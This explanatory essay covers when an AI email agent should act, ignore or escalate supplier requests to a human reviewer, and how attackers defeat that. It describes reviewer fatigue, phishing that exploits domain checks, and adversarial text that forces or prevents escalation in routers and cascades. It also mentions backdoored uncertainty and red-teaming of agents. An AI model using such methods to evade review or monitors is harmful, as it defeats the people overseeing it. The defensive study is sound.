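In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before running a command or use "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if the tester approved it.

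Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. In terms of learning to defer, there was almost no group of commands on which the testers did better than the classifier.

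Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval could not hurt them and they may have been less careful than usual, but they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. If so, tiredness explains only part of the fall. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped them all. It also covers coding commands rather than mail, and a reviewer can check little about a command except its text, while a bookkeeper can phone the supplier.

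Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Other studies suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on the setting. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchases. Those who saw a conventional prompt denied 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the harmless ones. Another group, shown better evidence, denied 76% of the unsafe requests. Many of these requests were harder to judge than Anthropic's dangerous commands, yet people caught far more of them. One likely reason is that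 half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers kept finding something wrong. A bookkeeper who sees one fraud in fifty requests is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. The other first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and users had personally approved 133 of them. The groups differed in more than the number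 of prompts, so this doesn't refute the idea that many prompts tire people. But 18 prompts are hardly exhausting, and people still approved much of the overreach.

Outside experiments, some people stop reviewing altogether. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described giving up because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An owner can't tell from a long record of approvals alone whether anyone read the requests.

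### The cost rule when the reviewer misses things

Let r be the share of bad requests that the reviewer catches, and assume for now that the reviewer approves every genuine one. As before, p is the probability that the request is genuine, A the cost of acting on a bad one, B the cost of ignoring a genuine one, and E the cost of a check. Escalating now costs

E + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × A

because some bad requests get past the reviewer and cause the full loss. Acting still costs (1 − p) × A. Escalating is cheaper than acting when

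E < (1 − p) × r × A, or p < 1 − E/(rA)

Ignoring still costs p × B. Escalating is cheaper than ignoring when

E + (1 − p)(1 − r)A < pB, or p > (E + (1 − r)A) / (B + (1 − r)A)

With r = 1 these are the old thresholds. For the bank details, A is $2,000, B is $50 and E is $5. No one has measured how many forged bank details a bookkeeper catches, so take r = 0.136 from Anthropic's testers purely as an illustration. Then rA is $272 and (1 − r)A is $1,728, which gives

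- upper threshold: 1 − 5/272 = 98.2%
- lower threshold: 1,733/1,778 = 97.5%

A perfect reviewer is worth asking whenever p is between 10% and 99.75%, but this reviewer is worth asking only in a band less than one percentage point wide. The email that is 98% likely to be genuine is barely inside that band. Acting on it costs $40, while escalating it costs $5 plus 0.02 × $1,728, or $39.56. Escalating therefore saves 44 cents, compared with $35 if the reviewer were perfect.

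The band changes quickly with the catch rate:

| Share of bad requests caught | Where the figure comes from | Escalate when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumed in the original rule | 10% and 99.75% |
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, better evidence | 91.6% and 99.7% |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 96.1% and 99.4% |
| 17% | Anthropic, early in a session | 97.4% and 98.5% |
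| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 97.5% and 98.2% |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 prompts | Never |

The band closes when r falls to E(A + B)/(AB), which is 10.25% here. Below that, the $5 check costs more than the losses it prevents, whatever the value of p.

Reviewers also reject genuine requests. If the reviewer rejects a share s of them and each rejection causes a loss of B, escalating adds p × s × B to the expected loss. With a conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected about 8% of harmless requests. That rate narrows their band from 96.1–99.4% to about 96.4–99.0%.

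When the reviewer is this poor, the agent should act alone more often under the formula. That is right only if nothing else can change, because acting alone on the 98% email still loses $40 on average. Suppose the bookkeeper stops approving requests at a glance, which saves almost nothing, and instead rings the supplier every time, which costs $15 and catches 95% of the frauds. Escalating the same email then costs $15 plus 0.02 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $17, which is less than half the loss from acting alone. For bank details, the owner should therefore specify what the bookkeeper does with an escalated message as carefully as when the agent should escalate.

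### When the reviewer gets tired

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that r changes during the day, and that each escalation may affect how well the reviewer handles the next. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build this into learning to defer. Their system, FALCON, takes into account both the current case and n, the number of cases the person has already reviewed in the session. In their model, a reviewer's accuracy first improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

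accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))

Here k sets how steeply accuracy declines, and n₀ is the number of cases at which it is halfway between its peak and its floor. If the peak is 100%, the floor 70%, k 0.1 and n₀ 38, accuracy is about 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60. Only cases sent to the reviewer count towards n, and the count resets each day.

FALCON uses reinforcement learning to decide when to defer to a human reviewer. It receives a reward for each correct decision by the human or the machine, and a penalty if it goes outside a set budget of reviews. Because it accounts for fatigue, it can send a difficult case to a fresh reviewer and handle an equally difficult one itself later, when the reviewer is tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues compared it with four methods that ignore fatigue, averaging accuracy over every possible division of the work. When the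 simulated reviewers stayed above 80% accuracy, FALCON scored 79.6% and the best rival 78.8%. When the reviewers' accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, FALCON scored 72.4% and the best rival 67.4%.

These reviewers were all simulated, and their task was to classify photographs. The researchers also simulated a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of detecting abnormalities in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, and FALCON again did best. But when the simulated reviewers err, they choose at random among the wrong answers. A tired person facing approval prompts probably errs toward approving, which is the costly error in payment fraud.

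*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that run commands and edit files. Turan wrote down 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the agent escalated those above a cut-off. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, because the scores could not separate the dangerous actions from the safe ones.

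Turan also tested how far reviewers agree on what is dangerous by having a language model label the same actions as three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. If people disagree as much, a reviewer's "error" will sometimes be a different view of acceptable risk, and r will depend on whose view the company adopts. This matters less for bank details, because whether an account belongs to the supplier is a matter of fact.

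Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The results depended on C:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
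| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything let more dangerous actions through than escalating about two thirds of the actions. With C at 25, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls to its floor of 20% after 65 reviews. Leaving the lowest-scoring actions to the agent is better, even though some of them are dangerous, because the reviewer is then still alert for the others.

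Turan assumed this fatigue curve without measurements, and says that the optimum below full escalation follows from that assumption. If the reviewer's catch rate never fell, escalating more actions would always let less danger through. The 64% and 72% also depend on one small set of actions labelled by one person, so companies should not copy them. Anthropic's study is some evidence that catch rates fall with volume, but its testers' catch rate began at about 17%, far below that of the perfect reviewer in Turan's simulation. Only a study of people reviewing real escalated messages could show whether such an optimum exists and where it is.

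If the supplier agent escalates harmless messages, it can make the bookkeeper worse at catching harmful ones. A bookkeeper who approves 40 questions about carton sizes before lunch may approve new bank details just as quickly at two o'clock.

### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

A hostile sender can exploit this. By sending enough messages that the agent will escalate, the sender can fill the queue, tire the reviewer and make it likelier that a bad request gets through. In Turan's simulation, an agent that escalated 26% of routine actions withstood a much larger volume than one that escalated 88%, but enough volume eventually overcame both. (A sender may also be able to mislead the part of the system that decides when to defer, which is a separate problem.)

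Some adjustments that make sense on an ordinary busy day help such a sender. If the agent counts a long queue as a higher cost of escalation, E rises and the upper threshold falls. At $15 a check, a forgery that looks 99.5% genuine no longer reaches the bookkeeper. A system like FALCON similarly handles more cases itself when the reviewer is tired. The sender can then influence whether the agent or a person decides by changing how much it sends. For actions with a high A, the company should make the overflow wait and never let the agent approve it by default. An honest supplier then gets paid into the old account or, at worst, has to wait.

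Rate limits keep one sender from using up the reviewer's day. The company could let each known supplier take up at most two of the bookkeeper's 20 daily checks and hold any further requests until the next day. A limit on each address does little against someone who can create new addresses, so all unknown senders should share one allowance. A flood of requests from strangers would then delay honest new suppliers, but not existing ones. Someone who has taken over a known supplier's mailbox would still get that supplier's two checks.

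Batching reduces the number of separate decisions. If 50 emails ask the company to send money to the same new account, the bookkeeper can investigate the account once and decide all 50 together. Reviewing requests in two sessions a day also interrupts the bookkeeper less than 20 separate alerts would. People may examine one larger decision more carefully than many small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual permission requests. But users can reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the figures aren't evidence that they would catch more fraud. A batch should contain only requests that would have the same effect, or one forged account could go unnoticed among 19 genuine ones.

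The company can also make submitting harder. Naito (2026) analyses this in *Flow-by-Flow* for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and AI has made submissions easy to write. Reviewers can keep up only while the number of submissions times the time each one needs stays within their capacity. If that load grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring only delays the overload. At 30% growth, doubling the staff delays it by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Slowing the growth delays it longer, and a limit per submitter does that directly. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month.

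Naito proposes using a program to estimate each submission's review load from features it can count, such as pages and references, and capping the total load admitted for review. Submissions above the cap go through a slower route, such as a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. The program doesn't judge content, so persuasive wording can't lower the estimate. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if the effect on load wore off within about six years.

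In a milder version for a supplier inbox, the company might accept new bank details only through a form that requires the supplier's login and a three-day wait. An honest supplier changes banks once in several years and will hardly notice the extra work. Someone who sends thousands of requests would need thousands of logins. But a fraudster with one stolen login and one invoice for $88,000 will fill in the form and wait three days, so the bookkeeper still has to make the phone call.

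## How a sender can make a message look safer or harder than it is

A form with a login and a three-day wait limits how many requests a fraudster can send, but not how convincing each one looks. The agent relies largely on the sender's own text to estimate the probability that a request is genuine. If a fraudster makes a fraudulent request to change bank details look routine, the estimate rises above the upper threshold and the agent makes the change alone.

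Senders can also lower the estimate by making harmless questions look difficult. The agent then escalates them, which uses up the bookkeeper's day. The agent may also ignore a genuine warning, such as the label supplier writing to say that a thief has taken over its mailbox, if the message looks like junk.

### Making a risky request look routine

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) measured how often email agents fall for ordinary phishing, emails written to trick people into opening a harmful link. The benchmark, PhishNChips, contains 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. Eleven models judged every email under ten system prompts (the standing instructions an owner gives an agent), for 220,000 judgments in total. The agent had to proceed with the link or block it, and could not escalate.

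The owner's instructions greatly affected how many phishing emails got through. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% when its prompt put security first, and 97% when the prompt described an assistant to a busy executive who valued efficiency. Averaged over all eleven models, the security prompt let through 7% and the efficiency prompt 55%. But the security prompt also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails, compared with 26% for the efficiency prompt. The efficiency prompt contains nothing malicious, and a company could easily write a similar one for an agent meant to save time.

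Litvak then looked for prompts that would catch more phishing with fewer false alarms. In one, the model was instructed to compare the domain in the sender's address, the part after the @ sign, with the domain of the link. The two seldom match in ordinary phishing. GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails with this prompt, up from an average of 32.8% with the six general prompts. It blocked 3.8% of the legitimate emails.

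In 73 of the phishing emails, however, the domains did match, because the attacker controlled both. GPT-4o-mini caught just 30.1% of those. The averages for all eleven models show the same reversal:

| Instruction to the model | Other phishing caught | Phishing with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the email, with no further guidance | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
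| Compare the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Compare the domains and distrust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |

The 73 emails were not harder in themselves, since the models caught more of them than of the others when they had no guidance. The instruction to compare domains led the models to accept them. Litvak read the replies in which a model let one of these emails through and explained why, and 98% cited the matching domains. In about a tenth, the model had noticed something odd, such as a strange link address, but dismissed it because the main check had passed. (The other 39% of the failures came with replies too short to analyse.)

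The prompt said to decide "primarily" on the domains, but many models treated the domain comparison as the only test. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of all phishing under the general prompts but 75.4% under this one. Qwen 3 kept weighing other evidence and caught 94.5% of the phishing emails with matching domains, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 6.8%.

Litvak's next prompt allowed the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the 73 emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6% but blocked 51.9% of legitimate mail. Litvak also retested three models on ten emails that had fooled all of them under this prompt. Two models let through nine and the third let through seven. Litvak takes this as evidence of a limit on what prompts can achieve. But the emails were chosen because they had already fooled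 these models, so they were likely to fool them again, and the retest doesn't show where that limit is.

A language model wrote the text of all 2,000 emails in the corpus, although the phishing links were real. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the sender's domain matched the link's, which makes any prompt that relies on a match look better than it is. The models also had no record of earlier correspondence and no results from the standard checks on a sender's identity. With only 73 emails in the critical group, each model's figure is uncertain by 10 to 12 percentage points. The large average drop is more reliable than any single model's score. Litvak chose fast, cheap models available in March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

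### Weighing missed fraud against false alarms

To compare the 110 combinations of model and prompt, Litvak introduced a metric called Safetility:

Safetility = recall² × 1 / (1 + (FPR/0.10)⁵)

Recall is the share of phishing caught, and FPR is the false-alarm rate. The fifth power makes the score fall sharply once the false-alarm rate passes 10%. GPT-4o-mini with the domain prompt scores 87.1%. GPT-5.2 with a general prompt caught 81.5% of the phishing but had a 22.2% false-alarm rate, so it scores only 1.2%. Litvak considers four of the 110 combinations attractive to deploy, and all four did much worse on the emails with matching domains. Putting GPT-4o-mini's 30.1% recall on those emails into the formula cuts its score from 87.1% to about 9%.

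Safetility suits an agent that can only allow or block, because blocking half the legitimate mail would make such an agent useless. An agent that can escalate loses much less from a false alarm. Suppose the supplier company receives 1,000 requests to change bank details, 20 of them fraudulent, and all 20 frauds satisfy the domain check. A missed fraud costs $2,000 and a check by a perfect bookkeeper costs $5. If the agent escalated whatever it would have blocked, Litvak's figures for the prompt with permission to override would give these costs:

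- GPT-4o-mini: about $9,800, nearly all of it from 4.7 missed frauds
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: about $3,200, mostly from 528 checks
- no agent, with the bookkeeper checking everything: $5,000

The Claude combination is the cheapest here, although Litvak calls it "operationally unusable". The comparison assumes that rates measured on links would hold for bank details, and that the bookkeeper stays alert through 528 checks, which is doubtful. Still, it shows that giving a filter a third option can reverse its ranking, so a company should compare filters using its own costs.

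### Why correct reasoning can still fail

The models that accepted the 73 emails read the domains correctly and followed their instructions, but they made the wrong decision because a matching domain no longer indicated what it had before.

Suppose that one in fifty requests to change bank details is fraudulent, and that the domains match in 98% of genuine requests and 7% of fraudulent ones. Before the agent checks the domains, the odds that a request is genuine are 49 to 1. A match is 14 times as common among genuine requests, so it raises the odds to 686 to 1, a 99.85% probability that the request is genuine. That is above the company's 99.75% threshold, so the agent should act.

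Once every fraudster uses a matching domain, a match is about as common among frauds as among genuine requests. The odds that a request is genuine therefore stay near 49 to 1, or about 98%. An agent that still multiplies the odds by 14 will act without checking, at an average cost of $40, when a check costs $5. Its mistake is to rely on the 7% figure, which describes fraudsters who had no reason to make the domains match.

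An attacker can satisfy any rule specific enough to be effective if the rule relies on signals the sender controls, such as tone, wording, a plausible business context or the choice of domain. Litvak concludes that this is true of all effective rules, which is too strong, because a fraudster can't easily change what the real supplier says when the bookkeeper calls a number already on file.

Comparing a message with other records helps for the same reason, provided that the sender can't alter them. *ClawSafety* (2026), which tested agents' vulnerability to emails from trusted senders, describes an agent that compared the values in an email with five other files. The files agreed with one another and contradicted the email, so the agent flagged the email as likely fraud. In a later attempt, the agent found that all five sources agreed and accepted the fraudulent value. Five matching records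 are strong evidence only if someone would have to falsify each one separately.

### How a few frauds change the error rate

A sender doesn't have to fool the agent often to make acting alone a bad policy. Suppose that over a year the agent gives its highest score to 10,000 messages, and 10 of them (0.1%) are frauds. If each fraud loses $2,000 and each check costs $5, the frauds cost $20,000, while checking every message would cost $50,000, so the agent should act on all of them alone. Once more than 25 of the messages (0.25%) are frauds, checking them all costs less.

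Now suppose fraudsters learn what earns the highest score and send 50 more frauds written to get it. The group then contains 60 frauds among 10,050 messages, or 0.6%. Losses rise to $120,000, and checking every message would have cost much less. Even 16 extra frauds would have pushed the fraud rate past break-even.

The number of messages with the highest score has grown by only half a percent, so the company would see little sign of the problem in its records. A stricter cut-off would not help, because the new frauds already have the highest score. A sender who can get frauds scored this way voids the statistical guarantees for abstention.

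PhishNChips suggests that a jump of this size is realistic. If one request in fifty is fraudulent and GPT-4o-mini's original rates apply, about 0.13% of the requests it accepts are fraudulent, well below break-even. If all the fraudsters use matching domains, that share rises to about 1.5%.

### Making a routine message look hard

A sender can waste a company's money with harmless messages that are difficult for its agent to handle, even if the agent never makes a wrong payment. Researchers have studied this mostly outside email, by attacking a model's stated confidence or the component that decides which cases to pass on.

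In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for changes to the wording of questions that would most reduce a model's stated confidence, while trying to preserve the questions' meaning. They report that average confidence fell by up to 30%. Their main tests used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, both now old. In a smaller set of tests on GPT-4o and a larger Llama model, average confidence fell by about four to seven percentage points. The attacks lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 38% to 47% of the questions, by an average of 11 or 12 points on those questions, and changed 13% to 25% of its correct answers.

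Attacks that other researchers had designed to cause wrong answers lowered confidence by no more than 5%, so a large reduction seems to require an attack aimed at confidence itself. Averaging several answers did not reliably prevent such a reduction. Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or counterproductive. Some of their strongest attacks altered the system prompt, which someone can't do just by sending an email.

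A five-point drop in confidence matters only when the agent's confidence is near a threshold. If the agent is 99.9% sure that a change of bank details is genuine, a drop to 95% makes it escalate the request, but a cautious company would have the bookkeeper check that request anyway. A request to move a delivery at 98% confidence would fall to 93%, still well above the 75% threshold for deliveries. An attacker who wanted to flood the bookkeeper with delivery requests would have to lower the agent's confidence further. Obadinma and Zhu tried only to lower confidence, so their results don't show how easily a sender could raise it.

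An earlier attack could raise a model's uncertainty without changing its answer, but the attacker had to tamper with the model first. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four open models to spread their probabilities almost evenly over the possible answers whenever a question contained a chosen signal. In most settings, the attack worked on every test question, and the models behaved normally when the signal was absent. The attack also enlarged the answer sets produced by conformal prediction, so an agent that relied on those sets would escalate messages containing the signal. An ordinary sender can't retrain the company's model, but a company that downloads a model from an unknown publisher risks getting one that has been tampered with.

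A closer parallel to escalation is a router, a small classifier that sends easy questions to a cheap language model and difficult ones to an expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) added text to questions that made them look more complex to the router. On four open-source routers, the share of questions sent to the expensive model rose from 43–81% to 88–100%. The same added text worked on many different questions, and the answers were generally no worse. Simply telling the router that a question was complex did not work well, so the attack exploited how the router scored text rather than getting it to follow instructions.

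Shafran and colleagues also added text they had developed against the open-source routers to questions sent to commercial routers, without knowing how those worked. The results varied by service. On one, 79% to 91% of the questions that would have gone to the cheap model went to the expensive one, and the total cost rose by a factor of about 1.7. On another, with the same pair of models, only 15% to 21% moved. On a third, some texts moved every question and others moved none.

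A filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered questions for one router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. After Shafran and colleagues made the added text look more natural, the filter caught none in their example. They also suggest looking for users whose questions go to the expensive model unusually often. Similarly, an email company could watch for senders whose messages the agent escalates unusually often, which would work even if each message looked natural.

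### Forcing or preventing escalation

In a cascade, a weak model answers first, and a decision module either accepts its answer or passes the question to a stronger model. This is very similar to an agent that escalates to a person. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked both the weak model and the decision module, and could push the cascade towards escalating or away from it. In one cascade that classified news headlines, the results were:

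| | Accuracy | Average cost (normalised tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 13.4 |
| Attack that prevents escalation | 23% | 7.3 |
| Attack that forces escalation | 63% | 22.5 |

Preventing escalation made the cascade cheaper but far less accurate, because the decision module accepted the weak model's wrong answers. A company that judged its supplier agent by how few messages reached the bookkeeper could mistake such an attack for an improvement.

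Sun and colleagues cut accuracy by as much as 84.6% of its normal level, or raised the token cost by as much as 148.9%. These figures come from attackers who knew the whole system. But an attack developed on one cascade also worked on others, including some built from commercial models whose internals the attackers couldn't see. The accuracy of one of those cascades fell from 93.5% to between 74% and 76%.

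Filters recovered only part of the loss. In the headline cascade, the best of three filters raised accuracy under attack from 23% to 50%. Stricter settings also interfered with normal inputs. One filter, at its strictest, stopped roughly 80% of the attacks but interfered with about 46% of normal inputs. Another stopped about a quarter of the attacks and interfered with only 6.5% of normal inputs. In an inbox where nearly all the mail comes from honest suppliers, the first filter would mostly disrupt them.

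Learned deferral has the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) tested systems that assign each case to a model or to one of several experts. In their main image experiment, a model and three simulated experts, one of them weak, classified photographs in 100 categories. Slight changes to the photographs caused the system to assign them badly, and accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%. When the attack steered photographs to the weak expert, it fell to 13.4%.

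The attack did not affect the experts' answers, so all the damage came from sending cases to the wrong expert. In the supplier's office, the equivalent would be sending a change of bank details to a temporary worker who can't phone suppliers, while the bookkeeper answers questions about cartons. An attacker who knows which reviewer is careless could gain more from reaching that person than from avoiding review.

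Montreuil and colleagues also developed a training method, SARD, that teaches the system to make the same assignment when a case changes slightly. A system trained this way was 49.8% accurate under the general attack and 64.8% accurate under the attack aimed at the weak expert. But it was only 67.0% accurate on unaltered photographs, 5.8 points below the ordinary system.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. If all errors are equally harmful, SARD is better under the general attack only when more than about 15% of cases are attacks. If 2% of cases are attacks, it is better when an error on an attacked case is at least nine times as harmful as an ordinary error. That would be plausible for bank details, where acting on a fraud does 40 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine change. On two other tasks, predicting house prices and detecting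 objects in pictures, SARD lost little or no performance on normal inputs.

### When a genuine warning looks like junk

A sender can affect how the agent interprets somebody else's email, even though they usually can't edit it. Suppose the label supplier loses control of its mailbox and sends its warning from a new address, with a link to a notice on its bank's website. The warning has an unfamiliar sender, an urgent tone and a link to a different domain, all of which also occur in phishing. If fraudsters have recently sent false warnings in the supplier's name, the real one will look like another fake.

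None of these studies measured how often agents ignore genuine warnings. PhishNChips comes closest, with a further test on 100 legitimate emails whose links pointed to a different domain from the sender's, as happens when a colleague shares a document or a meeting invitation. When prompted to compare domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of these emails and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%, compared with 3.8% and 1.1% of legitimate emails on the main benchmark. The 100 emails were also synthetic, and none was a fraud warning, but a rule that rejects ordinary shared documents would probably reject the supplier's notice too.

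If a genuine warning would prevent a $2,000 loss and each check costs $5, then under the cost rule the agent should ignore a warning only when it is less than 0.25% likely to be genuine. The threshold for an ordinary change of bank details was 10%. The agent should therefore send the bookkeeper nearly every message that claims to report a fraud.

Anyone can write a false warning, so a hostile sender can easily use up the bookkeeper's time this way. The company could batch warnings about the same supplier. While the warnings wait for review, the agent can hold changes to that supplier's account. This does little harm if the supplier is still being paid into an account the company has already verified. The hold should not stop those payments, or a false warning could harm the supplier.

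### Which results apply to email

Most of the attacks on confidence, cascades and deferral made only small changes to an existing input, but an email sender doesn't have that limit. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) assumes an attacker better suited to email, who can write any text, rearrange it and surround a request with misleading context. An email system could therefore do worse than the low accuracy that Montreuil and colleagues measured, and their defence is guaranteed only against small changes to an input.

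In other ways email is harder to attack. The largest effects came from attackers who could inspect the system and test thousands of variations, but a fraudster normally sees only whether the agent replies and what it does. The email must also still make its request, and a person may read it later. If a question is surrounded by nonsense, a bookkeeper can dismiss it in seconds, so it wastes less time than a real dispute.

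Not knowing which system a company uses hinders a sender only partly. Text developed against one router or cascade often worked on another, and a fraudster can rent the same commercial model as the company and practise on it. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark of email agents, includes attacks that improve in response to the target agent's behaviour while keeping the emails realistic. It also has separate measures for whether an agent recognises phishing and whether it does what the email asks. An agent could call a message suspicious in its summary and still forward the attached invoice, so a high detection rate alone wouldn't show that it was safe.

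Litvak's results apply most directly, because the emails were complete messages and the attacker needed no access to the model. They are good evidence that a sender can make a risky email look routine by satisfying a signal the agent trusts, although the exact rates depend on the synthetic corpus. The studies of routers and deferral show that the component that decides who handles a case can fail even when everyone who might handle it is competent, but they don't estimate how often this would happen in an inbox.

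A sender may not need any of these techniques to waste a reviewer's time, though. The sums in the box supplier's disputed delivery, with its three part-shipments and two credit notes, really are hard. Anyone can invent a similar dispute, and an agent that escalates it has judged its difficulty correctly. Limiting how many checks each sender can use would prevent this, whereas better confidence estimates would not.

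## Deciding by sender, authority and effect

A fraudster controls every word of an email, but not the phone number in the company's records or the list of accounts the company has paid before. An agent can base its decision on facts the sender doesn't control, and read the message only to find out what the sender wants. It then has to check who sent the message, what that sender is allowed to ask for, whether the company could undo the result, and where any money or data would go.

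### Checks that don't depend on the wording

A display name is no evidence of identity, because the sender types it. The standard email authentication checks make it hard for a stranger to send mail from the label supplier's exact domain, but they can't show who is using the supplier's mailbox. The hijacked mailbox in the IRONSCALES case passed its check.

Even a sender whose identity is certain may lack authority. The box supplier, for example, isn't entitled to copies of the label supplier's purchase orders. The company has to keep a record of what each sender may ask for, and store it where incoming messages can't change it.

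Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed. A company can correct a wrong delivery date with a phone call, but it can't take back a driver's home address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. Companies can make more actions reversible. The coding system that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses for its tests undoes blocked commands and gives the agent the reason. A supplier agent could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or save new bank details as a draft that the payment system doesn't use.

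The same action can be routine or harmful depending on its destination. Sending a purchase order to the label supplier's address on file tells the supplier nothing new, but sending it to an unfamiliar address may reveal prices to a competitor or help a thief forge an invoice.

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) combine such considerations by dividing a score for trust in the agent's information and plan by a score for the action's risk. The agent acts alone if the ratio is high, asks a person if it is in between, and refuses if it is low. This resembles the two-threshold rule, but an owner would still have to work out what a given trust score means in money.

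No program can tell in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary computation and deletes everything if the computation finishes. A program that could predict whether this agent will break its permissions could also tell whether any computation finishes, which is known to be impossible. But a company can block a forbidden action without predicting whether its agent will try it. If the payment system rejects any new account that lacks the bookkeeper's approval, the agent can't add one without that approval, whatever it has read.

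### The bank-details request under such a policy

The label supplier's request to change its bank details comes from its usual email address and passes the authentication check, so the agent knows which mailbox sent it. The company's policy lets a supplier request this change but lets only the bookkeeper approve it. Anyone can reverse the edit until the next payment, but that payment would go to an account the company has never paid, and the money may then be gone. The agent therefore saves the new details as a draft, leaves the old account in place, and escalates the request.

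The bookkeeper calls the phone number that was on file before the email arrived and asks the supplier to read out its bank account number. A phone number in the email's signature could belong to the thief, and so could one that the supplier appeared to update by email last week. The policy must therefore treat a new phone number as strictly as a new bank account.

Suppose again that one request in fifty is fraudulent and that the call exposes 95% of the frauds. Among the requests that the call confirms, the share that are genuine is

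0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05) ≈ 99.9%

This is above the 99.75% threshold, so the agent can now activate the draft. The calculation doesn't use the email's wording, so a better-written forgery wouldn't change the result.

The same policy lets the agent handle much of the supplier's other mail alone:

| Request from the supplier's usual address | Can the company undo it? | Where does it lead? | Course |
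|---|---|---|---|
| Move a delivery by one day | Yes, with a phone call | The company's own warehouse | Act |
| Send a copy of its purchase order | No | The address on file | Act |
| Send that copy to a new address | No | An unknown address | Escalate |
| Change its bank details | Not after the next payment | An unknown account | Escalate and ring the supplier |

### Agents that guess who is in charge

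Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, show what can happen without such a policy. They gave agents built on OpenClaw their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a virtual computer. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Each agent's instructions named its owner but gave it no reliable way to recognise that person.

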